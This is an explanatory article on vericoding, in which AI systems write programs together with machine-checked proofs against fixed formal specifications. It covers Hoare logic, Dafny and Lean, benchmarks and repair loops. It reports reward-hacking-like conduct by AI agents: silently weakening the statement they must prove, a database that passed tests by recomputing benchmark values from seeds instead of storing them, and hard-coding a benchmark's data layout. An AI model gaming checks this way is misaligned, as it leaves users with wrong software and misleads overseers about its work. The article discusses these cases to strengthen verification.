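# Vericoding: AI systems that write programs together with machine-checked proofs

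## Specifications, programs and machine-checked proofs

In vericoding, a person writes a formal specification, which states in a logical language what a program must do, precisely enough for a machine to reason about it. An AI system then writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Separate software, called a proof checker, mechanically checks whether the proof is valid. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave the method its name, in contrast to "vibe coding", where an AI system writes code from a description in ordinary language and nobody proves anything about it. Only the AI system's part is new. Vericoding takes its concepts and tools from formal verification, the discipline of proving programs correct, which is some seventy-five years old.

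### Testing and proof

Programmers normally look for errors by running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. Dijkstra (1970) concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* that such testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was a circuit in a university computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody could know in advance which ones they would ask for.

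Testing can show that a function is correct if it has finitely many inputs and a programmer checks the answer for every one, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. But most useful functions have too many inputs for this, or infinitely many. For example, a program might look for the largest number in a list by starting from 0 and moving up whenever it meets something bigger. It fails only when all the numbers are negative, so a tester who never tries such a list won't find the error. Errors in real software can go undetected for a long time in the same way. Bursuc and colleagues mention the Shellshock flaw in the Bash command shell, which remained in Unix systems for 25 years.

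A proof is based on the text of the program and needs no sample runs. To prove a theorem about all triangles, a mathematician reasons about one triangle without fixing its angles. Similarly, to prove something about a list-processing program, one reasons about a list *s* without fixing its contents. The conclusion then holds for every list the specification covers, including those no tester thought of. But the proof establishes only what the specification demands. In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, Fedorin (2026) treats whether a specification matches its purpose as a wholly separate question from whether the program obeys it.

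### A specification for the largest number

A function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list is small enough to specify in full. It is also one of the oldest examples in the field: Peter Naur verified a program for the task in 1966, before anyone had published formal rules for such proofs. In Dafny, a programming language with verification built in, the specification looks like this:

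```
method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> s[i] <= m
```

The top line names the function, its input (a sequence *s* of integers) and its output (an integer *m*). `|s|` is the length of the sequence, so the `requires` line restricts the function to non-empty sequences. An empty sequence has no largest element, so without this restriction no program could meet the specification. Under the first `ensures` line, the result must occur in the sequence. Under the second, the element at every position *i*, from 0 up to the end of the sequence, must be at most *m*. (The arrow `==>` means "implies".) The specification doesn't fix a method, so a programmer may scan the sequence from left to right, or sort it and take the last element.

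The `requires` line is a precondition, which states what the program may assume about its inputs. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold of the output. As the Dafny project's introductory guide explains, the caller must establish the precondition, so Dafny rejects any call where it cannot prove that the list is non-empty. The programmer who writes `Largest` may assume the precondition and must establish the postconditions. The caller can rely only on the postconditions, because Dafny checks each method separately and ignores the bodies of the others.

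The two `ensures` lines together capture "largest", and each list has exactly one right answer. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a test file in that Linux distribution's Dafny package, has nearly the same specification and includes a proof that the answer is unique. If two numbers, *m1* and *m2*, both satisfy the postconditions for the same list, then *m1* is at most *m2*, because *m1* occurs in the list and no element exceeds *m2*. By the same argument, *m2* is at most *m1*, so they are equal. If either line were missing, some wrong programs would pass.

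### Hoare triples, loops and lemmas

The standard notation for a claim of this kind is the Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. It means that if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation, with the brackets placed slightly differently, and gave a rule of inference for each kind of statement in a simple programming language, so a proof can follow the program's text piece by piece.

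The rule for assignment works backwards. For a statement to hold after `x := t`, the same statement with *x* replaced by *t* must hold before it. Suppose a program for `Largest` begins with `m := s[0]`, which takes the first element as a provisional answer. For "*m* occurs in *s*" to hold afterwards, "*s*[0] occurs in *s*" must hold before. It does, because the precondition guarantees that the list has a first element.

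Loops are harder because the program text often doesn't show how many times a loop will run. Proofs about loops therefore use a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and after each pass through it. If {I and B} C {I} holds, then so does {I} while B do C {I and not B}. This means that if one pass of the loop body C preserves the invariant I whenever the loop condition B is true, then any number of passes preserves it, and B is false once the loop has stopped.

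A post on the Dafny project's blog has a good small case, a program for the whole-number square root of *N*. The postcondition is r² ≤ N < (r+1)². The program sets *r* to 0 and adds 1 to it for as long as (r+1)² ≤ N. The program is correct, and Dafny nonetheless fails to verify it until someone adds one line, the invariant r² ≤ N. With that line the argument goes through:

- Before the loop *r* is 0, and 0 ≤ N.
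- The body runs only when (r+1)² ≤ N. Adding 1 to *r* turns that condition into r² ≤ N, so the invariant holds again.
- When the loop stops, its condition is false, which means N < (r+1)². The invariant supplies the other half of the postcondition.

For a program that scans a list for its largest element, the invariant is that the current candidate occurs in the list and no element read so far exceeds it. Choosing an invariant takes some skill, because it has to stay true through every pass of the loop and be strong enough to prove the postcondition at the end. For example, "*r* is not negative" is an invariant of the square-root loop, but it is too weak to prove the postcondition.

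A Hoare triple describes only what holds if the program finishes. The Dafny guide notes that if a programmer deleted the whole body of a loop, every invariant would still hold because nothing changes, but the loop would run forever. A full proof of correctness therefore includes a proof of termination. The usual technique goes back to a 1949 lecture by Alan Turing, described in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019). The programmer names a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot do so indefinitely. For the square root, N − r works because it drops by 1 on each pass and the invariant keeps it from going below zero. Dafny guesses such quantities for simple loops, and the programmer supplies them for the rest.

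Larger proofs also need helper lemmas, which are intermediate results used to prove the specification. An automatic tool proves some of these without any help, such as the lemma in *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) that no even number above 2 is prime. Other lemmas need more work from the programmer. *Verus* (2023), which presents a verification tool for the Rust programming language, includes a program that computes Fibonacci numbers in 64-bit arithmetic. To show that no intermediate value grows too large for 64 bits, the proof uses the fact that the Fibonacci sequence never decreases. The tool's automatic component cannot generate the induction needed to prove that fact, so the programmer has to state the lemma and write the induction.

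### Two kinds of tool

Dafny and Verus take one approach to mechanising this. Each tool takes the program, its specification and its invariants and computes formulas called verification conditions, which guarantee that the program is correct if they are all true. For the square-root loop, one condition is that if r² ≤ N but (r+1)² ≤ N is false, then r² ≤ N < (r+1)². Both tools pass these formulas to Z3, an SMT solver, which is an automatic search program that can decide many logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data. The programmer adds hints to the code, such as invariants and lemmas, instead of writing out the proof step by step. Verus erases these hints before compilation, so they do not slow the finished program.

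When verification fails, the tool reports where in the file the failure occurred. *VeruSteer* (2026) reports that Verus's messages also give the kind of failure (for instance, an invariant that does not hold at the end of the loop body) and the offending expression. The message does not establish the cause. The Dafny guide lists two main causes, a real mismatch between code and specification and a solver that could not find the proof, and notes that they can be difficult to tell apart. For example, the square-root program fails verification without its invariant, even though the code is correct.

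Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, and work differently. In Lean the program is a definition and its specification is a theorem about that definition, which stands separately in the file. For the largest-number function the theorem could be:

```
theorem largest_spec (s : List Int) (h : s ≠ []) :
    largest s ∈ s ∧ ∀ x ∈ s, x ≤ largest s
```

The hypothesis `h` is the precondition, and the second line contains both postconditions. To prove the theorem, a person or an AI system writes a series of commands called tactics, such as one to argue by induction on the length of the list. According to the Rocq manual, the tactics gradually build a "proof term", an explicit formal object, and a small core program called the kernel checks that this object proves the theorem. Tactics can therefore be elaborate and even contain errors, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof term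 they produce.

Kernel-based tools take more labour, since the user has to prove much that an SMT solver would settle automatically. The two approaches have been moving closer together. The Lean reference manual gives the project's goal as combining a small kernel with the convenience of SMT solvers. Kernel-based tools still require the user to trust less software when they report success.

### Why verification stayed rare, and what AI changes

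Hoare predicted in 1969 that proofs of substantial programs would not become common until proof techniques were much more powerful, and that they would not be easy even then. The best-known example of the difficulty is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the innermost part of the system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the kernel's C code conforms to a formal specification. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C. The proof has 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 person-years to design and write the kernel.

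About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof specific to seL4. Klein and colleagues thought that the proof for a second, similar kernel would need only 6. Even by the most favourable of these figures, the proof took several times as much work as the program. It also did not cover quite all of the code. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines, which excludes the code that starts the machine.

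Student projects and a port to another type of processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The verification then found 144 more. Many were simple mistakes, such as typing errors, but these were often serious enough to crash the kernel or create a security hole.

Changing verified software also takes a lot of work. When the seL4 team added one feature that amounted to less than 5% of the code, the change broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year. That much work may be acceptable for an aircraft or a military system, but it was infeasible for ordinary software, which changes every week.

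AI systems are relevant to this effort because the most laborious part, writing the proof, is also the part that a machine can check. A bad attempt at a proof wastes only some computing time, and the AI system can read the error message and try again without a person watching. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a researcher who works on a verified compiler describes leaving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to prove one of the compiler's transformations correct in Rocq. It produced some 7,800 lines of proof in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. The researcher wrote none of the new proof code, but this was a favourable case because the agent could imitate the earlier proof, and the researcher explained the reasoning to it in words at the few points where it got stuck.

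The same essay lists larger efforts. In one, Ilya Sergey used AI assistants to produce a 39,000-line Lean proof about the Move programming language in less than a month. By comparison, the seL4 team averaged roughly 10,000 lines per person-year. Line counts from different proof assistants are hard to compare, and the seL4 team had to invent much of its method, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

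The essay also warns that AI systems sometimes silently weaken the statement they are supposed to prove, to make the proof easier. A proof checker cannot detect this, because the weaker statement may be true and its proof valid. Someone therefore has to settle the specification and keep it unchanged. The top-level specification of seL4 took about four person-months, a tiny share of the project, but the first stage of the proof led the team to make some 300 changes to it. Some of these only made the proof easier, but about half of all the changes at that stage, including those to the more detailed design beneath the specification, involved errors in the algorithms or the design.

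## What counts as vericoding and what does not

The definition of vericoding centers on a specification that someone settles in advance and that the AI system may not change. Bursuc and colleagues introduced the word in September 2025. In a vericoding task as they defined it, a language model receives a formal specification and a context containing the definitions that the specification relies on, such as data structures and mathematical functions. The model must return an implementation and a proof that it meets the specification, along with any helper functions and lemmas these need.

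One of their tasks asks for the addition of binary numbers, written as lists of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first. The context defines a function `str2int` that turns such a list into the number it stands for, so 0, 1, 1 becomes 6. For any two valid lists *v1* and *v2*, the specification demands another valid list as the result, with

str2int(add(v1, v2)) = str2int(v1) + str2int(v2).

The model fills in the body of `add` and the proof. Most tasks in the benchmark require a single function like this one, but some require several that have to work together. In one such task, the model writes the insert and remove operations of a heap, a data structure used for sorting, and proves that removing the elements one by one yields a sorted list.

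The model may rewrite its program between attempts, for instance because another version is easier to prove correct, but the specification stays fixed. This combination distinguishes vericoding from related tasks.

### Neighbouring methods

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025), a co-author of the benchmark, distinguished vericoding from vibe coding and from what he called "auto verification". In auto verification, the program already exists and the AI system only proves that it meets its specification. The table adds three more methods.

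| Method | The human supplies | The AI system produces | The check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe coding | A description in ordinary language | A program | Nothing in particular, though the user may try the program out |
| Test-driven generation | A description and a set of tests | A program | The program's behaviour on the tested inputs |
| Auto-verification | A program and a formal specification | A proof, with any invariants and helper lemmas | Whether the proof shows that the existing program meets the specification |
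| Vericoding | A formal specification and its context | A program, a proof and any helpers | Whether the proof shows that the new program meets the specification |
| Joint generation | A description in ordinary language | A specification, a program and a proof | Whether the proof shows that the program meets the AI system's own specification |
| Pure theorem proving | A mathematical statement in a formal language | A proof | Whether the proof establishes the statement |

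There is no sharp boundary between vibe coding and test-driven generation. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes HumanEval, a collection of programming problems, as a benchmark where a program succeeds if it passes a finite set of tests. Bursuc and colleagues list it under vibe coding. Neither method guarantees that a program is correct on untested inputs.

Pure theorem proving is close to vericoding, since a specification in Lean is itself a theorem. But a mathematician who gives an AI system a theorem has fixed the whole statement. In vericoding, the statement refers to a program that the AI system has yet to write, so its choice of program partly determines what it has to prove. For example, it can choose a simple, slow method if the specification has no speed requirement.

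In auto-verification, the AI system must prove a given program correct. If the program violates the specification, no proof exists, and the system can at best report the bug. Tegmark nevertheless called auto-verification the easier task, and success rates in 2025 were higher. The same distinction applies to larger software. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark made of whole Lean repositories, has a main mode in which agents write every implementation as well as the proofs, and contrasts this with earlier benchmarks that supply the implementation and require only the proof.

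Joint generation, like vibe coding, starts from a request in ordinary language. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026), for example, presents a system that writes a C program together with its specification in ACSL, a notation for stating what C functions must do. Because the AI system writes the specification its program is checked against, a wrong program can pass if the specification is too weak. Suppose a user asks for the largest number in a list. The system could write a specification whose only postcondition is that the result occurs in the list, then write a program that always returns the first element. The proof checker would accept a proof that this program meets the specification. In vericoding, the user has already supplied a specification that also requires that no number in the list be larger than the result, so the same program could not be proved correct.

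### A database that passed its tests without storing data

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that illustrates what can go unnoticed in a program when no proof is required. Its system, Jitskit, uses AI agents to build key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The agents had much more guidance than in vibe coding. Structured cards described the hardware, the expected traffic and the required properties, and each version had to pass correctness tests and run fast.

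After about twelve rounds without progress, one version handled roughly six times as many requests per second. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that answers read requests. The benchmark used a fixed rule to generate each value from the key and a small seed, and the agent had found that rule. Instead of storing the values, its program kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever a test requested it. The program passed because the returned bytes always matched the bytes written.

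A formal specification for a key-value store would naturally require that, for every key *k* and value *v*, reading *k* after writing *v* to it returns *v*, unless something else has written to *k* in between. No proof could show that the seed program meets this requirement. In the sample workload that Liu and colleagues print, a value is 100 bytes long, so there are 2^800 possible values, but a 16-byte seed can distinguish only 2^128 of them. Many values would therefore share a seed, and the program could return at most one of them correctly.

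Vericoding would have prevented the failure only if the specification had included the words "every value". *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis by much of the same team, distinguishes three gaps. A requirement gap is a difference between what people want and what they wrote down, and a model gap is a difference between the conditions they assumed and the real ones. An evaluation gap exists if the check accepts a program that violates the written requirements under the assumed conditions. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap but not the other two.

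Krentsel and colleagues attribute the database failure to the requirement gap and the model gap. Nobody had stated that the store must preserve arbitrary values, and the test values were predictable. They write that few people would think to state this requirement, and that they hadn't either. A specification that assumed values like the benchmark's would have accepted the seed program and its proof. Still, a formal specification makes this mistake less likely, because whoever writes it has to say which values *v* may take, and "all of them" is the easiest thing to write.

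GenDB-V, a later AI-generated database engine, is formally verified but shows a milder form of the same behaviour. Database Architects' blog post *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) reports that in one of the engine's modes, the agents had hard-coded the layout of the benchmark's data, such as the fact that customer number *k* always sits in row *k* − 1. The code also checks whether the data follow that layout. A specification that covers all data more or less forces this check, because the shortcut gives wrong answers on data with any other layout. The agents were still fitting their program to the benchmark, and the post objects to comparing speed that way.

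### Program synthesis before language models

Automatically deriving a program from a specification is called program synthesis, an idea much older than language models. Bursuc and colleagues use the term in their subtitle, "formally verified program synthesis".

Deductive synthesis, which Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger developed around 1980, derives a program from a proof. To get a program that finds the largest number in a list, one would prove that every non-empty list has an element that no other element exceeds. The proof is by induction. In a list with one element, that element is the largest. In a longer list, the largest is the greater of the first element and the largest of the rest. This proof, read as instructions, is a recursive program that is correct by construction. But a person or a machine has to find the proof first, and automatic provers managed this only for small programs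 unless an expert guided them.

Syntax-guided synthesis replaces deduction with search. The user supplies a specification and a grammar, which lists the expressions that may occur in the program. To find the larger of two numbers *x* and *y*, the grammar might allow *x*, *y*, comparisons and "if … then … else". The specification requires the result to be at least *x*, at least *y*, and equal to one of them. A typical synthesizer first tries the program "*x*". An SMT solver finds a counterexample, say *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, and the search then discards every candidate that fails on this pair. It tries "*y*", which fails on *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, and eventually reaches "if *x* ≤ *y* then *y* else *x*", which has no counterexample. The number of candidates grows so quickly with program length that the method is suited mainly to short expressions.

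Language models removed the need for a small grammar. A model trained on a lot of code can propose a whole function with loops in Dafny or Rust, along with the invariants and lemmas. Unlike vericoding, the earlier methods could establish that a finite grammar contained no solution, by searching all of it. The user learns almost nothing when a language model fails, because the task may be impossible or the model may have needed one more attempt.

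### Borderline cases

Real projects do not always fit one row of the table. Four kinds of case come up often enough to need a ruling.

#### A description alongside the specification

Bursuc and colleagues' definition of vericoding allows the task to include a description in ordinary language, but in their survey of related work they write that the model receives none. The definition is the better guide. A description can help the model guess what sort of program to write, but the proof checker doesn't use it, so a program that violates the specification fails even if it matches the description.

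The descriptions also seem to matter little in practice. Bursuc and colleagues added them to the prompt and repeated their experiment on Verina, a set of Lean tasks that they had also translated into Dafny and Verus. They found no statistically significant improvement, and the results were slightly worse on average.

#### A specification drafted by AI

In a January 2026 workshop abstract, Bursuc and colleagues describe formal verification as proof that code meets "human-written specifications". Yet they had language models translate many of the benchmark's specifications from one verification language into another. Some translations were poor and some specifications were too weak, but the researchers still consider these "perfectly valid vericoding tasks, just different tasks than originally intended".

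The model's task is the same whoever drafted the specification, because the specification is fixed before the model writes the program. A whole project should count as vericoding only if a person approves the specification before the program is written and the specification does not change afterward. If nobody approves it, or if the AI system may loosen it when a proof fails, the project is joint generation. A project can meet this requirement even if a careless reader approved a bad specification.

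The requirement applies to the specification that the user relies on. Large proofs also contain a specification for each internal function. These have the same role as helper lemmas, and AI agents can write them freely. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes agents verifying xv6, an operating-system kernel, with 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The agents write specifications for individual functions inside the kernel. If these conflict, Rocq rejects the proof of the top-level theorem, which depends on them all.

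#### Existing code that the AI system changes

Auto-verification usually involves at least small changes to the program. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) first rewrote the code for a benchmark of 159 Rust programs to avoid features that their tool could not translate into Lean. The algorithms stayed the same, and agents then had to prove theorems about them without changing the theorems or the code. This still counts as auto-verification, as does a project in which an AI system corrects a few lines because the proof exposed a bug.

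*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a case at the other end, lean-zip, a data-compression library written in Lean under Kim Morrison's lead. Its central theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the implementation to make it faster, and a change was kept only if the theorem was proved again for the new code. In one published benchmark, the library compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation, though other libraries were faster than both. This is vericoding except that the agents started from existing code each time. They were free to replace any of that code, and only the theorem was fixed.

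A useful test is whether the user would mind if the AI system discarded the old program and wrote a new one. Someone who wants to know whether software already in use is correct would mind, because a proof about the new program would not show that the old one is correct. A lean-zip user would hardly mind, provided that the new version was as fast and the theorem still held. Many projects lie between these two cases, and for them a plain statement of what the AI system was allowed to change matters more than the label.

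#### A specification that contains the algorithm

A specification can define the right answer by giving a way to calculate it. Bursuc and colleagues found that some specifications in existing benchmarks repeat an implementation. The model can then copy the definition into the program, and the proof is trivial. Such a task meets the definition of vericoding, but the person who wrote the specification has already done the programming.

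To make copying harder in Dafny and Verus, Bursuc and colleagues use "ghost" functions, which can appear in specifications and proofs but not in the program that runs. In the Verus version of the binary addition task, `str2int` is a ghost function, so the model's program cannot call it to turn the lists into ordinary numbers and add those. They consider this only a partial remedy, since a model can still write its own executable version of a ghost function, and they expect models to do so.

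Copying the definition is no use, however, if it runs too slowly. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, give the example of a program that decides whether a number *n* is not prime. The specification defines a number as prime if it is greater than 1 and has exactly two divisors, which it counts by trying every number up to *n*. This definition can be run, but it takes very long for large *n*. The program tries possible divisors only up to the square root of *n*. For *n* around a million, it tries about a thousand candidates instead of a million.

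Their verifier split the claim that program and specification agree into 15 conditions and proved 14 automatically. The remaining condition was that a number above 1 is prime exactly when no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it, which is why the shortcut works. Although the specification contains an algorithm, the proof is still worth having, because the specification's slow algorithm is easy for a person to check and the program's fast one is harder.

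### A wider use of the word

Several works from 2026 use "vericoding" more broadly than the original definition. Feng and colleagues use it to mean generating the program, the specification and the proof from a description in ordinary language, which is joint generation in the table above. Tan, another co-author of the 2025 benchmark, defines it in the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) as aligning code, specification and proof, any of which can fail by itself. The thesis's central question, however, is the narrower one of how to produce verified code from written specifications.

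Li and Wang stretch the term differently, presenting their work on existing Rust programs as a contribution to vericoding. They describe a workflow where an agent writes the Rust function, a tool translates it into Lean, and an engineer "provides and approves the formal specification". An AI system wrote the program, but the program is fixed before anyone asks for a proof, so the remaining step is auto-verification. An engineer who writes the specification with the finished program in view may also describe what the program does instead of what it should do.

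The term "vericoding" has been used loosely from the start. Bursuc and colleagues treat specification writing as a separate problem, but their table of earlier work lists two benchmarks, Verina and CLEVER, under vericoding even though both also require the model to write specifications.

From here on, "vericoding" has its original, narrower meaning, in which the system receives a specification and has to prove that its program meets it. The wider sense is closer to what most people who want a program would like, since they start with a description and want the whole job done for them, but it makes results hard to compare. A system that writes its own specification can raise its success rate by choosing an easy one.

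## How an AI system writes the program and its proof together

A language model rarely gets both a program and its proof right on the first try. Vericoding systems therefore run the model in a loop with the proof checker, so the model can use the error messages to correct a rejected attempt.

### The generate, check and repair loop

Bursuc and colleagues ran the same loop for Dafny, Verus and Lean. Each task is a file with tagged sections. The sections that contain the specification and its context stay fixed. The others are holes: one for the body of the program, including any loop invariants, and one for helper functions and lemmas. Until the model fills it, a hole contains a placeholder such as Lean's `sorry`, which stands for a missing proof. The loop has six steps:

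1. The system sends the model the file, with instructions to return one block of text for each hole and nothing else.
2. The model returns its blocks.
3. The system inserts the blocks into the original file. Since the model returns no other part of the file, it can't simply reword the specification.
4. A validation script searches the blocks for known ways around the checker, such as Dafny's `assume` statement, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof.
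5. Dafny, Verus or Lean verifies the completed file.
6. If the file passes both checks, the model has solved the task. Otherwise the system sends it the error messages, the original file and the failed version, and the loop returns to step 2.

The system stops after five attempts, or ten for a set of difficult arithmetic tasks on very large numbers. The repair prompt includes an instruction to fix compilation errors first, because Dafny can't verify a file that doesn't compile. Some of the Lean tasks come with unit tests, which Bursuc and colleagues withhold from the model because it could otherwise easily write a program that works only on those tests.

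### The largest number in three attempts

The function `Largest` takes a non-empty sequence *s* and must return a number *m* that occurs in *s* and that no element of *s* exceeds. The following three attempts are invented, but they show typical behaviour. Suppose the model first fills the hole with this:

```
{
  m := 0;
  for i := 0 to |s|
  {
    if s[i] > m { m := s[i]; }
  }
}
```

On the test input [5, 3, 7], *m* goes from 0 to 5 and then to 7, which is the right answer. On [-4, -2] nothing exceeds 0, so the program returns 0, which isn't in the list.

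Dafny rejects this attempt without running it and reports that it could not prove either postcondition. The first, `m in s`, is false for [-4, -2]. The other is true of this program, because the final *m* is at least as large as every element the program has read. Dafny can't prove this postcondition because the loop has no invariant. After a loop changes a variable, Dafny can use only what the invariants state about its new value.

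With these errors in the prompt, the model changes the starting point:

```
{
  m := s[0];
  for i := 1 to |s|
  {
    if s[i] > m { m := s[i]; }
  }
}
```

This program is correct for every non-empty list, and on [-4, -2] it returns -2. But Dafny reports the same two failures as before, because the loop still has no invariant. The error messages don't show that the model's change fixed the bug, so the model could easily treat the change as useless and start rewriting a correct program.

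On the third attempt the model leaves the program alone and adds two lines:

```
{
  m := s[0];
  for i := 1 to |s|
    invariant m in s
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> s[k] <= m
  {
    if s[i] > m { m := s[i]; }
  }
}
```

Now the file verifies. The invariants give Dafny several proof obligations, which is Tan's term for the logical conditions that must hold for verification to succeed. For `Largest` they are easy enough to check by hand:

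| Invariant | It holds at the start | Each pass preserves it | At the end it implies the postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| `m in s` | *m* is `s[0]`, the first element | *m* either stays the same or becomes `s[i]`, which is also in *s* | It is the first postcondition |
| `forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> s[k] <= m` | *i* is 1, so it covers only `s[0]`, which equals *m* | The new *m* is at least the old *m* and at least `s[i]` | *i* has reached the length of *s*, so it covers every element |

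Invariants also make error messages more informative. If the model had added these two lines to the program that starts from 0, Dafny would have reported that `m in s` does not hold on entry to the loop. That message points almost directly at the faulty line `m := 0`.

Tan records a real model taking similar steps on a task called `max`. In its first attempt, one invariant required the maximum to equal the first element of the array, which stops being true when the loop finds a larger one. Two more attempts failed. In the fourth, the model split the postcondition into two parts, as in the table, requiring that the candidate occur among the elements read so far and that none of them exceed it. Dafny accepted that version.

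### Why the model chooses code and proof together

CLEVER and Verina, the two earlier Lean benchmarks, require the model to finish its program before it begins the proof. Bursuc and colleagues let the model revise both on every attempt.

That freedom is valuable because two equally correct programs can need very different proofs. A model could also implement `Largest` by sorting the sequence and returning the last element. It would then have to prove that the sorting code puts the elements in order without losing or adding any, and each sorting loop would need its own invariants. If the model gets stuck on that proof, it makes sense to replace the sorting code with a scan of the sequence. A system that could not change the program would have to keep trying to prove the sorting version correct.

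In Dafny and Verus, the program and proof are also hard to separate in the source code, because the invariants are written inside the loops and use the program's variables. If the model made `Largest` scan from right to left, the second invariant would have to describe the elements after position *i* instead of those before it.

Whether an attempt succeeds usually depends on the proof. Bursuc and colleagues found that language models write implementations easily but have more trouble with the proofs. They also found that longer solutions failed more often. Part of the reason is surely that hard tasks need longer solutions, but the finding is still a reason for a model to write a short program with a simple proof if the specification allows it.

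### Invariants in Dafny, tactics in Lean

The hints that a model writes for Dafny or Verus are mostly invariants, assertions (intermediate facts for the solver to prove and then use) and calls to helper lemmas. The solver works out the steps in between. For example, the proof of `Largest` needs no hint to show that a number at least as large as the old *m* is also at least as large as everything the old *m* exceeded.

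In Lean the model would more naturally write `largest` as a recursive function that compares the first element *x* with the largest of the rest. This version has no loop, so the model doesn't need to find an invariant. The proof is by induction on the list, and the induction hypothesis serves much the same purpose as an invariant.

While someone writes such a proof, Lean displays a proof state, which consists of the available facts and the goal still to prove. Let *r* be the largest element in the rest of the list. In the main step of the induction, the available facts are that *r* occurs in the rest of the list and that nothing there exceeds *r*. The goal is to prove that the greater of *x* and *r* occurs in the full list and that nothing in the full list exceeds it. One tactic might split this goal into two cases, one where *x* is greater than *r* and one where it isn't. Each case has its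 own proof state, and the model must supply a tactic for each.

The model may also need a helper lemma, such as the fact that the greater of two numbers is always one of the two. Lean's library already contains many such facts, so the hard part is often finding the right one and getting its name right. Tan observes that many Lean proofs are short once the model has found the right fact. Even when the overall plan is sound, a proof can fail because the model misremembers a lemma's name or does induction on the wrong variable.

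This makes feedback more important in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues point out that a person writing a Lean proof sees the proof state continuously, whereas their loop showed it to the model only five times per task. However, they suspect that models did worse in Lean mainly because their training had concentrated on mathematical theorems instead of programs.

### Agents that use tools and divide the proof

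One improvement is to let the model decide when to run the checker and what else to check. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give an agent up to 20 turns per task. On each turn it can verify its current file, run the program on an input of its choice, check that it has left the specification intact, or submit. The results stay in the conversation, and the best submission counts.

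Running the program can also resolve the ambiguity in the `Largest` example. The version that starts from 0 and the corrected version produce the same verification errors, but a single run on [-4, -2] tells them apart. ExVerus, a repair system for Verus that Tan reviews, finds such inputs automatically with an SMT solver and gives the model the concrete counterexample instead of the raw error message.

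Tan built a system for Lean that divides hard proofs into smaller ones. It first has a model attempt a complete proof. If that fails, a model writes a sketch with several intermediate claims left unproved. The system makes each claim a separate task, and splits it again if necessary. It then puts the finished pieces back into the original proof and has Lean check the whole, because pieces that are valid separately may still not fit together. The models can also inspect proof states and search Lean's library.

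Tan tested this on 26 Lean tasks that an earlier run had failed to solve, using GPT-5.3 Codex throughout. Direct generation with five rounds of repair solved 12. Direct generation with tools solved 6, though that run made only about a third as many calls to the model. Dividing the proofs, with tools available, solved 17. Adding a component that redirects or abandons attempts it judges not to be making progress raised the total to 18.

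The 18 solutions took 3,231 model calls, compared with 159 for direct repair, so some of the gain may come from trying more often. How the system uses its calls also matters. One configuration solved 15 tasks with 8,775 calls, while a later one that better balanced dividing, repairing and checking progress solved 17 with 5,104. Repair was especially important, as adding it to a simple method of dividing proofs raised the number of tasks solved from 7 to 14.

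Agents can also be given written advice, which takes fewer resources. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts diagnosed failed proofs and turned the lessons into reusable instructions, such as how to compare an invariant with the state the program actually reaches. The agents write specifications as well as proofs, so the task isn't vericoding in the narrow sense, but the proof problems are similar. In a controlled test on 31 programs, one model succeeded on 19 with the instructions and 15 with generic advice of the same length. Another succeeded on 16 with the instructions and 18 with the generic advice. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the benefit is unproven.

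### Searching over repairs

In the basic loop, the model revises its previous attempt each time. Bursuc and colleagues never restarted a task from scratch, and they say this may lock a model into a bad approach. The simplest remedy is to generate many independent attempts and keep the first that verifies, but then the model can't use the errors from one attempt to improve another.

AlphaVerus, which Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck presented in 2024, was an early system that combined the two ideas. In its repair method, called "treefinement", the model generates several different repairs of the same failed program, then further repairs of those, so the attempts form a tree. The verifier's output guides which branch to extend, and a bad repair affects only its own branch.

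AlphaVerus also addressed the shortage of verified Rust code. Bursuc and colleagues describe it as repeatedly translating programs from Dafny to Verus and using the verifier's feedback to improve. Successful translations become examples for later ones, so the collection grows without anyone writing new proofs. The model's weights don't change.

### Making training data with a verifier

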